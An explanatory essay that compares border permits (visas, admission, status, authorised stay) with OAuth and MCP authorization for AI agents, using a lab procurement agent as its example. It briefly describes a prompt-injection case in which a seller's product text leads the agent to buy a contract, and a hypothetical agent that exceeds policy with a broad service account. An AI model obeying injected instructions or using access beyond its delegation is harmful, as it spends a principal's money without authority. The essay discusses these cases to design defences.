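# Visas, Residence Permits and the Permissions of AI Agents

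## What do border regimes decide separately?

Border law governs which foreigners may enter a country, in what capacity, for how long and on what terms. A consulate abroad, an officer at the airport and an immigration office inland usually each decide part of this and keep their own records, and each can change its decision without changing the others.

Engineers and regulators now face a related problem with AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and take actions through software tools without a person approving each one. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, often inside systems that belong to someone else. For example, a shop's purchasing agent might log in to a supplier's ordering site and pay from the shop's bank account. Such an agent needs limited permissions that expire and can be revoked. How far can border permits serve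 as a model for these permissions, and where do agents differ too much from people for the model to work?

Everyday speech uses "visa" for several things that the law treats separately. The American system separates them more than the European or British system does, so it is the easiest place to start.

### The American sequence

Before asking to enter a country, a traveller needs an entry qualification, which is whatever the law requires a person to hold or show at that stage. For most people on a temporary trip to the United States (the law calls them nonimmigrants), this is a visa, and a consular officer of the State Department decides whether to issue it. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of visas*, the officer must refuse if the application, the applicant's papers or anything else the officer knows gives reason to believe that the applicant is ineligible.

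Whether a tourist gets a visa depends largely on whether the officer expects them to leave. Under the U.S. State Department's manual, consular officers look for a residence abroad, meaning the place where the person actually lives, and for a stay that will be temporary. Neither statute nor regulation defines "temporary", and under the manual a plan to stay longer than six months or a year does not settle the question by itself. In a borderline visitor or student case, the law also lets the officer issue the visa against a bond, which is money pledged to ensure that the traveller leaves.

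The visa in the passport records this decision and shows a class, such as tourist or student, and a period of validity. The State Department must also send an electronic copy of the visa file to border inspectors before the traveller arrives. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State sets the validity period, as far as practicable, to match what the traveller's own country gives Americans. A long visa can therefore reflect a bargain between two governments as much as confidence in the holder, and its length has little to do with how long the holder should stay.

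In *What the Visa Expiration Date Means*, the U.S. State Department describes a visa as "permission to apply to enter the United States". A visa does not entitle its holder to enter if an officer at the port of entry finds them inadmissible. Congress was concerned enough about misunderstandings to require a statement of this rule on every visa application.

Admission is the decision to let a particular person in. An officer of Customs and Border Protection, part of a different department, Homeland Security, makes this decision. The officer sees the traveller in person and has the passport, the visa and the consulate's file. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonimmigrant Classes* (2023), travellers must establish that they are admissible. They normally need a passport valid for six months beyond the planned visit, and they must agree to follow the terms of their admission and leave when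 it expires. The officer records the result on a form called the I-94, now usually electronic, or in a stamp. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Visa vs Status*, a guide for foreign students, the I-94 shows the date of entry, the status at entry and the authorised period of stay.

Status is the legal category in which the officer admits someone. Washington University in St. Louis tells its students that it is a "non-physical legal condition". People tend to look for their status in their passport and find a visa there instead. The visa shows which status a person is seeking, and admission confers it. The regulations list about seventy designations, among them B-2 for a visitor for pleasure, F-1 for a student and H-1B for one kind of skilled worker. Each has its own rules on who qualifies, how long they may stay and whether they may work, so the officer chooses a designation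 rather than setting terms for each person.

The authorised stay, the period for which an admitted person may remain, is also partly set in advance. The border officer decides how long a visitor can stay, as the State Department tells travellers, but only within limits set by regulation. The officer can admit a visitor for at most one year, and must give a B-2 tourist at least six months, even one who asks for less, unless a district director approves an exception for good cause.

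Conditions then limit what the person may do during the stay. Tourists may not take employment. Other nonimmigrants may do only the work that their status or a separate permission allows, and any unauthorised job counts as a failure to maintain status. So does wilfully refusing to give Homeland Security full and truthful information, or being convicted of a violent crime punishable by more than a year in prison. A person can therefore fall out of status months before the date on the I-94.

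The government keeps no running record of compliance with most of these conditions. Students are an exception, because their schools must report on them in SEVIS, the federal database through which the schools issue the I-20 form. A school cannot refuse by citing the federal student-records privacy law, because Homeland Security has waived that law for this purpose.

### A visa that outlives the stay, and a stay that outlives the visa

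Suppose a consular officer issues a woman a B-2 visa valid from 2 March 2026 to 1 March 2036. Visitor visas can last ten years, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *What is a Visa?* explains, while each admission typically lasts up to six months. She lands on 10 June 2026, and the border officer admits her until 9 December. If she is still in the country on 10 December and has not applied for more time, she has overstayed, although her visa has more than nine years left.

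She then loses the visa as well. The U.S. State Department warns that an overstay automatically voids a visa unless the traveller applied on time for an extension or a change of status and that application is still pending and not frivolous. If she had flown home in November, the visa would have stayed valid. She could have used it to return in April 2027, when a different officer would have given her a new date on a new record.

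Suppose a man receives a one-year F-1 visa on 1 August 2022 and arrives later that month for a two-year master's degree. Instead of an end date, his I-94 shows "D/S", for duration of status. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this means he may stay for as long as he is pursuing a full course of study at a certified school or doing authorised practical training afterwards. (Homeland Security has since moved to replace this arrangement with fixed dates.) When his visa expires on 31 July 2023, he can stay and continue his degree. Indiana University South Bend's *Visa versus Visa Status* points out that he needs a valid visa only when he enters the country.

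The expired visa starts to matter if he travels. He would need a new one to return from a winter holiday at home, but after a holiday of thirty days or less in Canada or Mexico, the regulations allow the old visa to count as revalidated. If he finishes his degree on 15 May 2024 and does no practical training, he has 60 days to leave, until 14 July. A student who withdraws with the school's permission has 15 days, and one who stops attending has none.

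### Changing one layer, or ending it

A person who wants to stay longer applies to a third body, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which is also within Homeland Security. The State Department tells visitors that it is not responsible for stays and cannot help with them.

When someone applies to extend a stay, USCIS looks at facts that did not exist when the consulate and the border officer made their decisions. It checks whether the applicant has kept to the terms of the status and applied before the stay ran out. If the application was late, it considers whether the circumstances were extraordinary and the delay was in proportion to them. Visitors can receive up to six months per extension. The decision is discretionary, and the applicant cannot appeal a refusal. A successful applicant gets a new I-94 but no new visa. The same is true of a change of status. A student who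 becomes an H-1B worker without leaving the country gets a new category, a new end date and new rights to work, but the student visa in the passport stays unchanged.

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it would have ended on its own. Under the U.S. Code, a consular officer or the Secretary of State may revoke a visa at any time, at their discretion, and the revocation invalidates the visa from the day it was issued. Airlines that have already carried the traveller face no penalty unless they had notice of the revocation before boarding.

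Revoking a visa does not by itself remove someone who is already in the country. The government has to bring a separate removal proceeding, in which the revocation can serve as a ground. A court can review the revocation only in that proceeding, and only if the revocation is the sole ground for removal. The regulations treat ending a nonimmigrant's status as another separate decision and list only a few ways to do it, such as a public notice on grounds of national security, diplomacy or public safety. In 2025, officials terminated the records of thousands of foreign students, which raised the question of whether they could go beyond that list.

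### Schengen: a stay that the law calculates

The Schengen area is the group of European countries that share an external border and have largely ended border checks between one another. It has the same broad sequence of consulate, border guard and stay, but divides the work differently.

The EU's Visa Code, formally *Regulation (EC) No 810/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), covers visas for short stays. Under Article 24 as adopted, the consulate examining an application decides separately how long the visa is valid (at most five years) and how long the holder may stay. In the United States, the border officer decides the length of stay.

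The border guard still makes a fresh decision about a traveller who holds a visa, because under Article 30 of the Visa Code a visa confers no automatic right of entry. The guard applies the conditions in Article 6 of the Schengen Borders Code, which the Belgian Immigration Office's *Entry Conditions for the Schengen area for a short stay* (2024) reproduces. The traveller needs a valid passport or similar document, a visa if their nationality requires one, a credible purpose and enough money, and must not be the subject of an alert or pose a threat to public order. The passport must be valid for at least three months after the planned departure, though under the Borders Code's title on *External Borders* a guard can waive this in an emergency.

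Only the border can establish that the person arriving is the one to whom the consulate issued the visa. The Council of the European Union (2015) justified using the visa database at the frontier on the ground that only a fingerprint check can confirm this with certainty. However well the consulate assessed the applicant, its assessment is of no use if somebody else is carrying the passport.

How long the visitor may stay is then largely a matter of counting days. The limit is 90 days in any 180-day period, and the period moves forward with each day of the stay. For each day, one counts how many of the 180 days ending on that day the person spent in the area, including the days of arrival and departure. The total must never exceed 90.

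A visitor who spends 60 days in Spain, from 1 March to 29 April 2027, and returns on 1 July has 30 days left and must leave by 30 July. Crossing a border and coming straight back does not extend the stay. The first spring day drops out of the 180-day window on 28 August, and another drops out each day after that, so the visitor could return on 28 August and stay for another 60 days.

All of this requires reliable records of entry and exit, though no officer needs to choose a date. Border guards traditionally kept these records by stamping travel documents in each direction, according to a European Parliament summary. In October 2025 the EU began to replace the stamps with an electronic register, the Entry/Exit System. *Regulation (EU) No 610/2013* (2013) also allows each member state to require visitors to report to its authorities, either on entry or within three working days.

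The American rules contain no such running total. Each admission starts a new period of stay, and officials judge whether a person is in effect living in the country through back-to-back visits. British officials also use judgment. Under the *Immigration Rules Appendix V*, a visitor must satisfy the decision maker that they will not live in the UK "for extended periods through frequent or successive visits". A running total is easier to predict than an official's judgment and harder to talk one's way around. It also doesn't depend on the reasons for a visit, so a grandparent with a sick grandchild and a person working illegally use up their days at the same rate.

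### The United Kingdom: one permission called leave

British law uses a single concept, "leave", to cover entry, length of stay and the conditions attached to it. Under the *Immigration Act 1971*, a person who is not a British citizen generally needs leave, meaning permission, to enter or remain in the country (Irish citizens are mostly exempt). Leave can be limited or indefinite, and limited leave can come with conditions on work, study, the use of public funds, residence and reporting to the authorities. Since January 2026 the possible conditions have also included electronic tagging and curfews, but the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Office, can impose these only on someone it considers a threat or connects with serious offending.

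This part of the Act does not deal separately with what Americans call status. The Immigration Rules cover it by setting out routes, each with its own requirements, length of stay and conditions. A standard visitor can normally stay for up to six months, with no access to public funds, no work outside a list of permitted activities and only limited study.

British law does divide decisions about leave between officials. Immigration officers give or refuse leave to enter, while the Secretary of State gives leave to remain and varies existing leave. Both must act by written notice to the person affected, unless the law allows another form, and that notice is the record. The Secretary of State may shorten or lengthen the period of leave, or add or drop a condition, without ending the leave itself. Removing the time limit also removes the conditions, so a person with indefinite leave has none.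 This is one of several ways in which long-term residence differs from a visit.

In any system of expiring permits, a permit can run out while its holder is waiting for an answer to a request for more time. Under section 3C of the Act, if the person applied before their leave ran out, that leave continues until there is a decision, and through any appeal or review they can bring from within the country. It lapses if they go abroad, and the Home Office may cancel it if they break a condition or have used deception in seeking to remain.

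The *Immigration Rules* have separate paragraphs on suspending leave, cancelling it, and refusing or cancelling it at the border. A deportation order is much more severe, because it requires the person to go, forbids them to return, and invalidates any leave they hold or later receive while the order is in force. An American visa revocation, by contrast, withdraws only the visa and leaves any other permission to a separate proceeding.

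### What the separation achieves

The facts that matter to these decisions become available at different times and in different places, so an official who had to decide everything at the consulate would be guessing about most of it. A consulate has time to study someone's home, job and finances, but it does so before the journey, and with a ten-year visa perhaps nine years before. The border officer can check the person's face and fingerprints against a file and ask about today's trip. An office like USCIS can find out only later whether the person did what they came to do.

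The later checks also make it easier for authorities to be generous early on. They can issue a ten-year visa because they make a new decision at each arrival, using whatever they have learned since. The visa would be reckless if it allowed ten years of residence, or even ten years of unexamined entries. Because each layer has its own record, officials can also make small corrections, such as extending a stay without reopening the visa, or changing a student's status to worker without sending the student home first.

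This separation causes confusion, mostly for travellers. According to the Miami Herald, the State Department still has to remind visitors that the border officer, and "NOT your visa expiration date", determines how long they may stay. A visitor who leaves late after misreading the date in good faith has still overstayed.

Separate decisions can also have joint effects. An overstay voids the visa, unauthorised work jeopardises the person's status, and a revoked visa can become a ground for removal. The law separates who decides and on what evidence, but legislators have linked some of the consequences, so a person can lose several layers of permission through one mistake.

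### Where the layers merge

Visa-free travel removes most of the first layer, the consular decision. A tourist from a country in the US Visa Waiver Program gets an online travel authorisation, known as ESTA, instead of seeing a consular officer. The border officer still decides whether to admit the tourist and sets the date by which they must leave, but has no earlier consular decision to build on. But the Code of Federal Regulations bars visitors under the programme from extending their stay. Britain has a similar arrangement for "non-visa nationals", who can normally ask for permission to enter when they arrive, after obtaining an Electronic Travel Authorisation where the rules call for one. If they want to stay as a visitor for more than six months, they have to apply from abroad like everyone else.

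The other merger does the opposite, making the border decision part of the visa. Since 2000 the *Immigration Act 1971* has allowed the Secretary of State to order that an entry visa "is to have effect as leave to enter", for a set or unlimited number of arrivals and with conditions attached. An order made that year gave most British visas this effect. A visitor with a ten-year British visa therefore already has permission to enter on landing, for up to six months on each visit.

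An officer at a British airport can still examine the visitor and cancel the leave, but the default has changed. The visitor already has leave, which stands unless an officer cancels it, whereas a traveller to the United States has not been admitted until an officer decides to admit them.

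## How do deployed AI agents get permission to act?

After meeting a border officer on arrival, a traveller may not meet another official for months, but software that uses somebody else's system can be checked every time it sends a request. Technology companies built many of the tools for these checks around 2010 so that one website could, for example, read a customer's calendar on another without learning the password. AI agents now use them too.

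A permission system does two jobs that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization decides what that party may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail in different ways. For example, a supplier can be certain which agent sent an order and still not know whether the agent may place that order for that customer.

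An agent usually shows its permission with a token, a digital credential that software presents to gain access. Each token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it allows. The system that receives the token compares the request with the scope, then carries out the request or refuses it. Engineers call the place where this happens an enforcement point.

### An order for pipette tips

Suppose a university laboratory runs a procurement agent that watches stock levels and buys supplies. The agent acts for the lab manager, who is its principal. One supplier lets agents search its catalogue and place orders through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools. A tool here is any outside function an agent can call, such as "create order".

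For permissions, MCP relies on OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give a program limited use of an account without handing over the password. The lab manager owns the account, and the agent's software is what OAuth calls the client. The supplier's ordering server holds what the agent needs to use. A separate authorization server, which the supplier or another company can run, signs the manager in and issues the tokens.

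The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules for this exchange. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, still described that revision as current in September.

The agent's software first needs an identifier that the authorization server recognises. Its developer can publish a short description of the software at a web address and use that address as the identifier. The supplier and the university can also agree on an identifier in advance. Older systems let software register itself on the spot, but MCP now keeps that method only for compatibility. Registration shows that somebody controls a web address or has made an arrangement with the supplier, but it doesn't involve any assessment of whether the agent is good at buying things.

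When the agent asks for the price of pipette tips, the supplier's server refuses because the agent has no token yet. The refusal points the software to the right authorization server and can also list the required scope, here `catalogue:read`. The software opens the authorization server's page in the manager's browser, where she signs in, sees what the software is asking for and approves it. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the software exchanges the code for a token.

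To stop a thief who intercepts that code from using it, the software generates a random secret at the start and sends the authorization server only a scrambled version. The software must then provide the original secret to collect the token. It also rejects the server's answer if the server's name differs from the one it recorded earlier. Software that runs somewhere secure can also prove its identity, for instance with a private key, but a program on a laptop usually can't keep a key secret well enough.

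The agent now reads the price list, finds the tips in stock and tries to order ten boxes. Its token covers only reading, so the server refuses again with a different error code and lists the missing scope, `orders:create`. The software asks for a token with that scope, the manager approves, and the agent resends the order, which the server accepts.

Under Model Context Protocol guidance, software in this position should request the new scope along with everything it has requested before, so that it doesn't lose a permission it still needs. This is practical, but it tends to expand an agent's permissions during a job, and nothing in the procedure narrows them again once the order is in. The software should also stop after a few failed attempts and treat the refusal as permanent, which seems sensible because it might otherwise keep trying.

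### Inside the token

OAuth leaves the format of a token open. Many authorization servers use a JSON Web Token, a short text with labelled fields and a digital signature that shows whether it has been altered. Others issue a random string, and the receiving server looks up the information linked to it. The supplier's server needs roughly the same information in either case.

| Field | In this example | What the supplier learns from it |
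|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The authorization server that the supplier uses | Whether the token comes from a source it trusts |
| Subject | The lab manager's account | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Intended recipient, or "audience" | The supplier's ordering server | Whether the token is meant for this server or another |
| Scope | `catalogue:read` and `orders:create` | Which kinds of request to accept |
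| Expiry time | 11:00 on 14 September 2026 | When to start refusing the token |

When someone approves access in a browser, the token's subject is normally that person, and another field identifies the software. When an agent obtains a token with no user involved, the agent is the subject. Two tokens can therefore allow the same order but leave different records of who was behind it.

The audience field stops a token for one supplier from working at another. The client must name the server it wants to use when it requests approval and again when it collects the token, and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers must reject any token that wasn't issued for them. But according to the protocol's security rules (2026), the tie between token and recipient depends on whether the authorization server supports it, so even a careful client and supplier can't create it by themselves.

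Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns in its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that such tokens and similar keys often sit unprotected in settings files and logs. Newer methods tie a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief needs the key as well. An early expiry time also limits the damage from a stolen token, although many clients also receive a refresh token that lets them get new access tokens without asking the user again.

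The supplier may still refuse a request that carries a valid token, because the university hasn't paid its bills or because this manager has no clearance to buy controlled chemicals. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a scope limits what an application may do for a user but does not define what the user may do. The server that holds the resource makes the final decision.

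Authorization is optional in MCP, so this procedure applies only where somebody has switched it on. A tool that runs on the same computer as the agent and communicates with it directly should take its credentials from the local environment, often a settings file, instead of using this procedure. The same agent may therefore have to pass an elaborate check to use the supplier's server, but edit the lab's files with whatever access the manager's laptop gives it.

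The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July changes as refinements to how MCP uses OAuth. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that the changes fix real faults in how a client connects to a server but leave agent identity, delegation, audit and decisions about individual requests to whoever deploys the agent. Tigera is a security vendor with an interest in pointing out that gap, but the complaint is largely fair. MCP servers must check a token's validity and scope with every request, but the core rules offer no standard way to record that the lab manager's agent asked another agent to do something, or why.

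### Borrowed authority

The quickest way to set up the procurement agent would be to skip most of this and give it the manager's password. NIST calls sharing credentials this way a common pattern, both with personal accounts and at work. The supplier would see the manager signing in, and its records would list her as the buyer for every order, whoever placed it. She could deny placing an order, and the university would have trouble proving that she had placed it.

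Passing the manager's own token to the agent is tidier but has much the same effect. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) calls this a blind spot, because an attacker who takes over the agent can do everything the token allows. If the agent calls other agents, all their actions appear under one identity.

Many developers run an agent on their own computer, under their own user account, because it is convenient and lets the agent work with their files immediately. The agent then has the developer's access to everything, including things irrelevant to the task, often without anyone having planned it. NIST expects such agents to remain in use and suggests confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can run code without reaching the rest.

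Another shortcut is to give the agent a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement assistant whose developers, short of time, give it an existing service account with broad purchasing powers. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has bought items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system approved the change automatically.

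Bradshaw invented the incident, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows how much can go wrong without a break-in. The account had permission to do each of these things because somebody had set it up for a different program that behaved predictably. In the story, nobody had agreed to answer for the agent, and the investigators had to work out what happened from chat records and tool logs.

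### An identity of its own

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and a limited share of the manager's authority. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, add that an agent should not pose as a user or as ordinary software and should act only with authority a user has delegated to it.

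With this arrangement, the supplier's record can show that the university's procurement agent placed the order on behalf of the lab manager. The university can then shut off the agent without locking the manager out of her account. It can also give her two agents with different powers, perhaps one that orders plastic consumables and another that only tracks deliveries.

Microsoft sells a system of this kind, Entra Agent ID, which it announced in May 2025. It gives each agent an entry in the directory an organisation uses for its employees, so administrators can grant, review and block an agent's access with tools they already know. Agents of the same kind share a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. An agent can request tokens in its own name or on behalf of a signed-in user. A university that already runs Microsoft's directory could therefore manage its procurement agent roughly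 as it manages a new member of staff, at least inside its own systems.

The supplier's side is harder, especially when the customer is a private individual. A shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password with the agent, the shop may be unable to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials for agents that link to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST also thinks that consumers will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier. That seems right, since people still share passwords despite long-standing warnings from security experts.

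Some of the basics are still unsettled. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how AI agents differ from other software agents, how an organisation might identify them and what metadata that requires. NIST's August post drew on the replies, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. For now, NIST's firmest advice is to use existing tools. The August post argues that organisations can already issue tokens that are narrow in scope and restricted to one recipient, and that most bad habits in agent deployments are decades old.

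### Passing on less than one has

Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another agent or program. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, the features of everyday sharing include being able to share without delay and to share only part of what one has. Security engineers call this partial sharing attenuation. For example, a car owner can give a valet the ignition key but not the glovebox key.

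Suppose the lab manager may spend up to £5,000 per order, cancel orders and change delivery addresses. She lets the agent order plastic consumables for up to £500 at a time. The agent passes the job of comparing prices to a second agent, which needs only to read the catalogue. If *M* is the set of things the manager may do, *A* the agent's set and *B* the second agent's, then proper attenuation requires

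*B* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *M*.

Each set lies within the one before it. If an attacker takes over the price-comparison agent, the attacker can read prices.

This rule is harder to keep when a request passes through several companies. Suppose the supplier's server has to book a delivery with a courier. Under MCP, servers may not accept or pass on tokens meant for someone else, so the supplier's server can't forward the agent's token. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes a standard alternative, token exchange. The supplier's server presents the token to an authorization server and names the courier service it needs to reach. It receives a new token that identifies the courier's service, the agent's software and the supplier's server, all of which the courier can check before accepting the booking.

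The ban on forwarding addresses an old weakness called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks or leads a program into using its own powers on their behalf. The supplier's server can probably book deliveries for any customer. If it doesn't check whose authority is behind each request, a customer might get it to redirect someone else's parcel. Surapani and colleagues see the same problem returning with agents, because the user who sets a task, the agent that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

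Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth works poorly for long chains of delegation. If a coding agent hands a job to a ticketing agent on behalf of a developer, the system needs several nested tokens. An issued token also keeps the same contents even if circumstances change. Since agents come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand, a fixed list of permitted actions will tend to either leave out useful actions or allow unsafe ones.

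Plain OAuth has no obvious way to express the manager's £500 limit, because `orders:create` covers an order of any size. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the client request more specific permission, such as to order plastic consumables from this supplier for up to £500. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, aims to carry information about the original authorization along a chain of calls. NIST mentions both as responses to overly coarse scopes, but each helps only once the authorization server, the client and the supplier have all adopted it.

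Ibrahim and Li treat delegation as a kind of contract. In contract law, a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and a third party, the obligee, is entitled to the performance. For AI agents, the contract becomes a set of conditions that a computer can check each time the agent makes a request. For example, the permission might expire after ten seconds, or the agent might be allowed to read a mailbox only from inside the company network.

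Their system stores permissions as relationships between people and things, for example that the lab manager is a "buyer" on the consumables account. To decide whether user *u* has relation *r* to object *o*, the system computes the set of users who have that relation and looks for *u* in it:

Check(*u*, *r*, *o*) is true if and only if *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *r*).

A relationship can carry a condition, and the system ignores the relationship if the condition isn't met at the time of the check. Ibrahim and Li add delegations and scopes as further relationships on top of an organisation's existing rules. The procurement agent can place an order only if the manager could place it herself, her delegation to the agent is in force, and the order falls within the agent's scope. If the university removes her buying rights at noon, an order the agent places at 12:01 also fails, even though nobody has changed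 the agent's own settings.

Formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions make the design credible as engineering, but the tests measure how long the checks take, not how well a real university would write its rules.

### Deciding at the moment of action

Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources from 2023 to 2026, similarly place the decision at the tool invocation, the moment when an agent tries to make something happen outside the model, such as reading a file, sending a message or buying pipette tips. Granting a broad credential at the start of a job settles too much too early. At each invocation, the system should establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which system and within what limits, and should keep evidence of the answer.

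They divide the parties into five layers. The human user is at the top, as the source of the authority, followed by the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any helper agents, and the tools. A request can fail at any layer. The lab manager might ask for something that university policy forbids, or the university might connect the agent to a tool that the manager has no right to use.

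Their basic test is that a person can trace every consequential action back to a human, that the action stays within what this human delegated, and that the human can contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably pass all three parts. They also set seven more technical requirements, and name limits on aggregation as the main one that existing mechanisms don't meet. Without such limits, the procurement agent could place twenty orders of £480 in one night, £9,600 in total, and each would pass a £500 per-order check.

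Ibrahim and Li have six requirements of their own:

- Agents have a distinct identity and act only under delegation.
- A delegation sets out its constraints and purposes as well as who acts for whom.
- The system tests each action against the agent's identity and its delegated authority at the time of the request.
- It keeps a faithful record, both for monitoring and for later investigation.
- Decisions take account of context, such as the time or the network location.
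- Organisations reuse their existing access rules instead of writing a new set for agents.

The requirement to reuse existing rules is easy to overlook, but it probably does the most to make the other requirements practical to meet. Universities, for example, already have rules about who may buy what, and few would write them all out again for software.

Both papers propose running these checks outside the AI model. An instruction such as "never spend more than £500" is useful, but the model may misread it, or other text may override it. Ordinary code that compares an order's price with the limit will refuse a £501 order whatever reasons the agent gives.

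Where the code runs also matters, because the supplier knows about its customers' accounts but not about the lab's budget or the university's rules on competitive quotes. The university knows these things and could place a gateway between its agents and the outside world to check each order before it leaves. The university and the supplier might then each check the order using information the other lacks. But an agent can bypass the gateway if it can reach the supplier by another route, so the university also needs to control which credentials the agent can obtain. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may find forgotten credentials or exploit a weakness to gain more access.

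### What a valid token leaves open

Suppose the lab manager approves `orders:create` on Monday and the agent orders forty litres of acetone on Thursday. The token is genuine, unexpired and covers the order, but it doesn't show that she wanted acetone. She approved a type of action before anyone knew which orders the agent would place, and the supplier has only that approval as evidence of what she wanted.

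The system could ask her to confirm each order. Confirmation is worthwhile for some orders, such as a large purchase or one from a new supplier. But NIST points out that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. Their approval is then weak evidence of what they wanted.

Prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads, is more troubling. A dishonest seller on the supplier's site might write in a product description that buyers must also order a two-year maintenance contract. If the agent treats this as part of its task, it orders the contract with a real token, from its usual software, under a delegation that the manager really made.

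Surapani and colleagues explain the problem with two diagrams of the same system. One traces authority from the manager to the university, the agent and the tool. The other traces information, including everything the agent has read. In the authority diagram, the maintenance contract looks proper. The information diagram would show that the idea came from a seller who had no authority over the lab's money. An ordinary access token doesn't record where an idea came from, so the supplier's server cannot compare the two. Surapani and colleagues would have the enforcement point consult both diagrams. This is much harder than checking an expiry time, because the agent's system must keep track of where its information came from and connect it to each proposed action.

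An agent can also make a bad purchase without an attacker or a misunderstanding. The manager wants cheaper pipette tips, and the agent buys some at half the price that do not fit the lab's pipettes. Or it buys a year's supply of an enzyme that will spoil in eight weeks. A tighter spending limit would have reduced the loss, and a rule about shelf life might have prevented the enzyme order. Without a rule against them, both orders are within the agent's authority, and the supplier has no reason to refuse them.

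## Does each layer of a permit have a counterpart in an agent's permissions?

A foreign student in the United States has a visa, an entry record and a school file, each managed by a different body, while the laboratory's procurement agent has a token. It helps to know who compares agents with travellers, and what they hope to gain, before matching the two.

### Harari's immigrants

The best-known comparison comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders to expect an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be millions of AIs that travel "at the speed of light without any need of visas". He expected them to bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. Harari doubted that the usual complaints about immigrants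 were true of all human immigrants, but he thought they would be true of AIs, which would take jobs, change the culture and be loyal to a company or government overseas, most probably in the United States or China.

Harari then asked whether countries would recognise these AIs as legal persons, which can own property or sue. Companies are legal persons in many countries, as are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but humans make the decisions for all of them. An AI could soon run a bank account or a company by itself. A country that refuses to recognise AIs as legal persons would still have to decide whether to let in AI-run companies from a country that does. Harari wanted leaders to decide now because he thinks they have already waited too long to decide about bots on social media.

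Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* reads Harari as opposing recognition and asks what he would do instead. It agrees that corporate legal personality, which spreads risk across a group of humans, suits AI badly because an AI is not such a group. But a ban does not solve the original problem. Systems that act more and more independently will cause harm, and the law can only look for a human to blame. Harari describes this growing independence at length but, on this account, offers no solution.

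That is a fair complaint, but visas don't settle the question of personhood. A tourist is a legal person before applying for a visa and remains one after a refusal. The procurement agent can order pipette tips without being a legal person, and if a court did recognise it as one, the supplier could still turn it away. Harari's remark about visas is only half right, because although a chatbot opened on a phone passes no checkpoint, an agent that tries to place an order in a supplier's system needs that system's permission.

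In November 2017, Tokyo's Shibuya ward gave a special residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the character of a seven-year-old boy. *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017) reported that the certificate was a publicity measure to make the ward's government more familiar to residents.

Vendors use the comparison too. MolTrust's *Agent walks up to a border* warns that agents will have to queue for a new visa at every border, and proposes something closer to a diplomatic passport, a single document accepted everywhere. This would save an agent's owner a lot of paperwork, but it would also remove much of the host's chance to make its own decision, which is what border regimes protect.

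### Words, designs and justifications

Someone who compares agents with travellers may be claiming that permits provide useful vocabulary, a design worth copying, or a justification for treating agents in a certain way.

When engineers say that an agent "has access", they may mean that its software is registered, that somebody approved it or that its token still works. Separate terms for these are worth using if they help people find the decision that went wrong and don't create false expectations.

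A design succeeds if it does something a simpler one can't, such as letting the university shorten the agent's access without repeating the whole approval, or stopping an agent whose owner has left. It doesn't matter whether the engineers were thinking of visas. But the benefit has to outweigh the added work and risk, because each extra layer means another record to maintain and another party to trust.

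Using the comparison to justify a rule for agents requires much more. Someone might argue that a country may shut out foreign agents because it may shut out foreigners, or that an agent deserves notice before it loses access because a migrant does. Either argument works only if the reasons behind the border rule also apply to agents. A migrant who loses permission to stay may lose a home and a job, which is a large part of the case for notice and appeals. The procurement agent has neither, though its principal may have a business that depends on the agent.

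There may be other reasons to give agents rights. In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) separate rights from moral personhood and from qualities such as consciousness. One of their arguments is that rights would counterbalance the power companies hold over AI systems. They also answer the objections that such rights would dilute human rights, that they would multiply without limit, and that legal duties alone could be enough. These arguments don't depend on a resemblance to visas, so the comparison adds little to them. Harari's speech relies more on the comparison because it applies worries about immigrants to AIs, but each worry would need its own evidence regardless.

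### The layers side by side

The table matches the layers of a border permit with the nearest things in the procurement agent's permissions.

| Border layer | What it settles | Nearest counterpart for the agent | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Who the traveller is | An identifier for the software | Partial: it may not show whose agent it is |
| Entry qualification | Whether the person may ask to come in | Registration, or an agreement with the supplier | Weak: nobody need assess the agent |
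| Admission | Whether to let this person in today | Issuing a token, then checking each request | Split between two events |
| Status | The category, with its rights and duties | A scope, or a role in the supplier's system | Partial |
| Authorised stay | How long the person may remain | The token's expiry time | Close |
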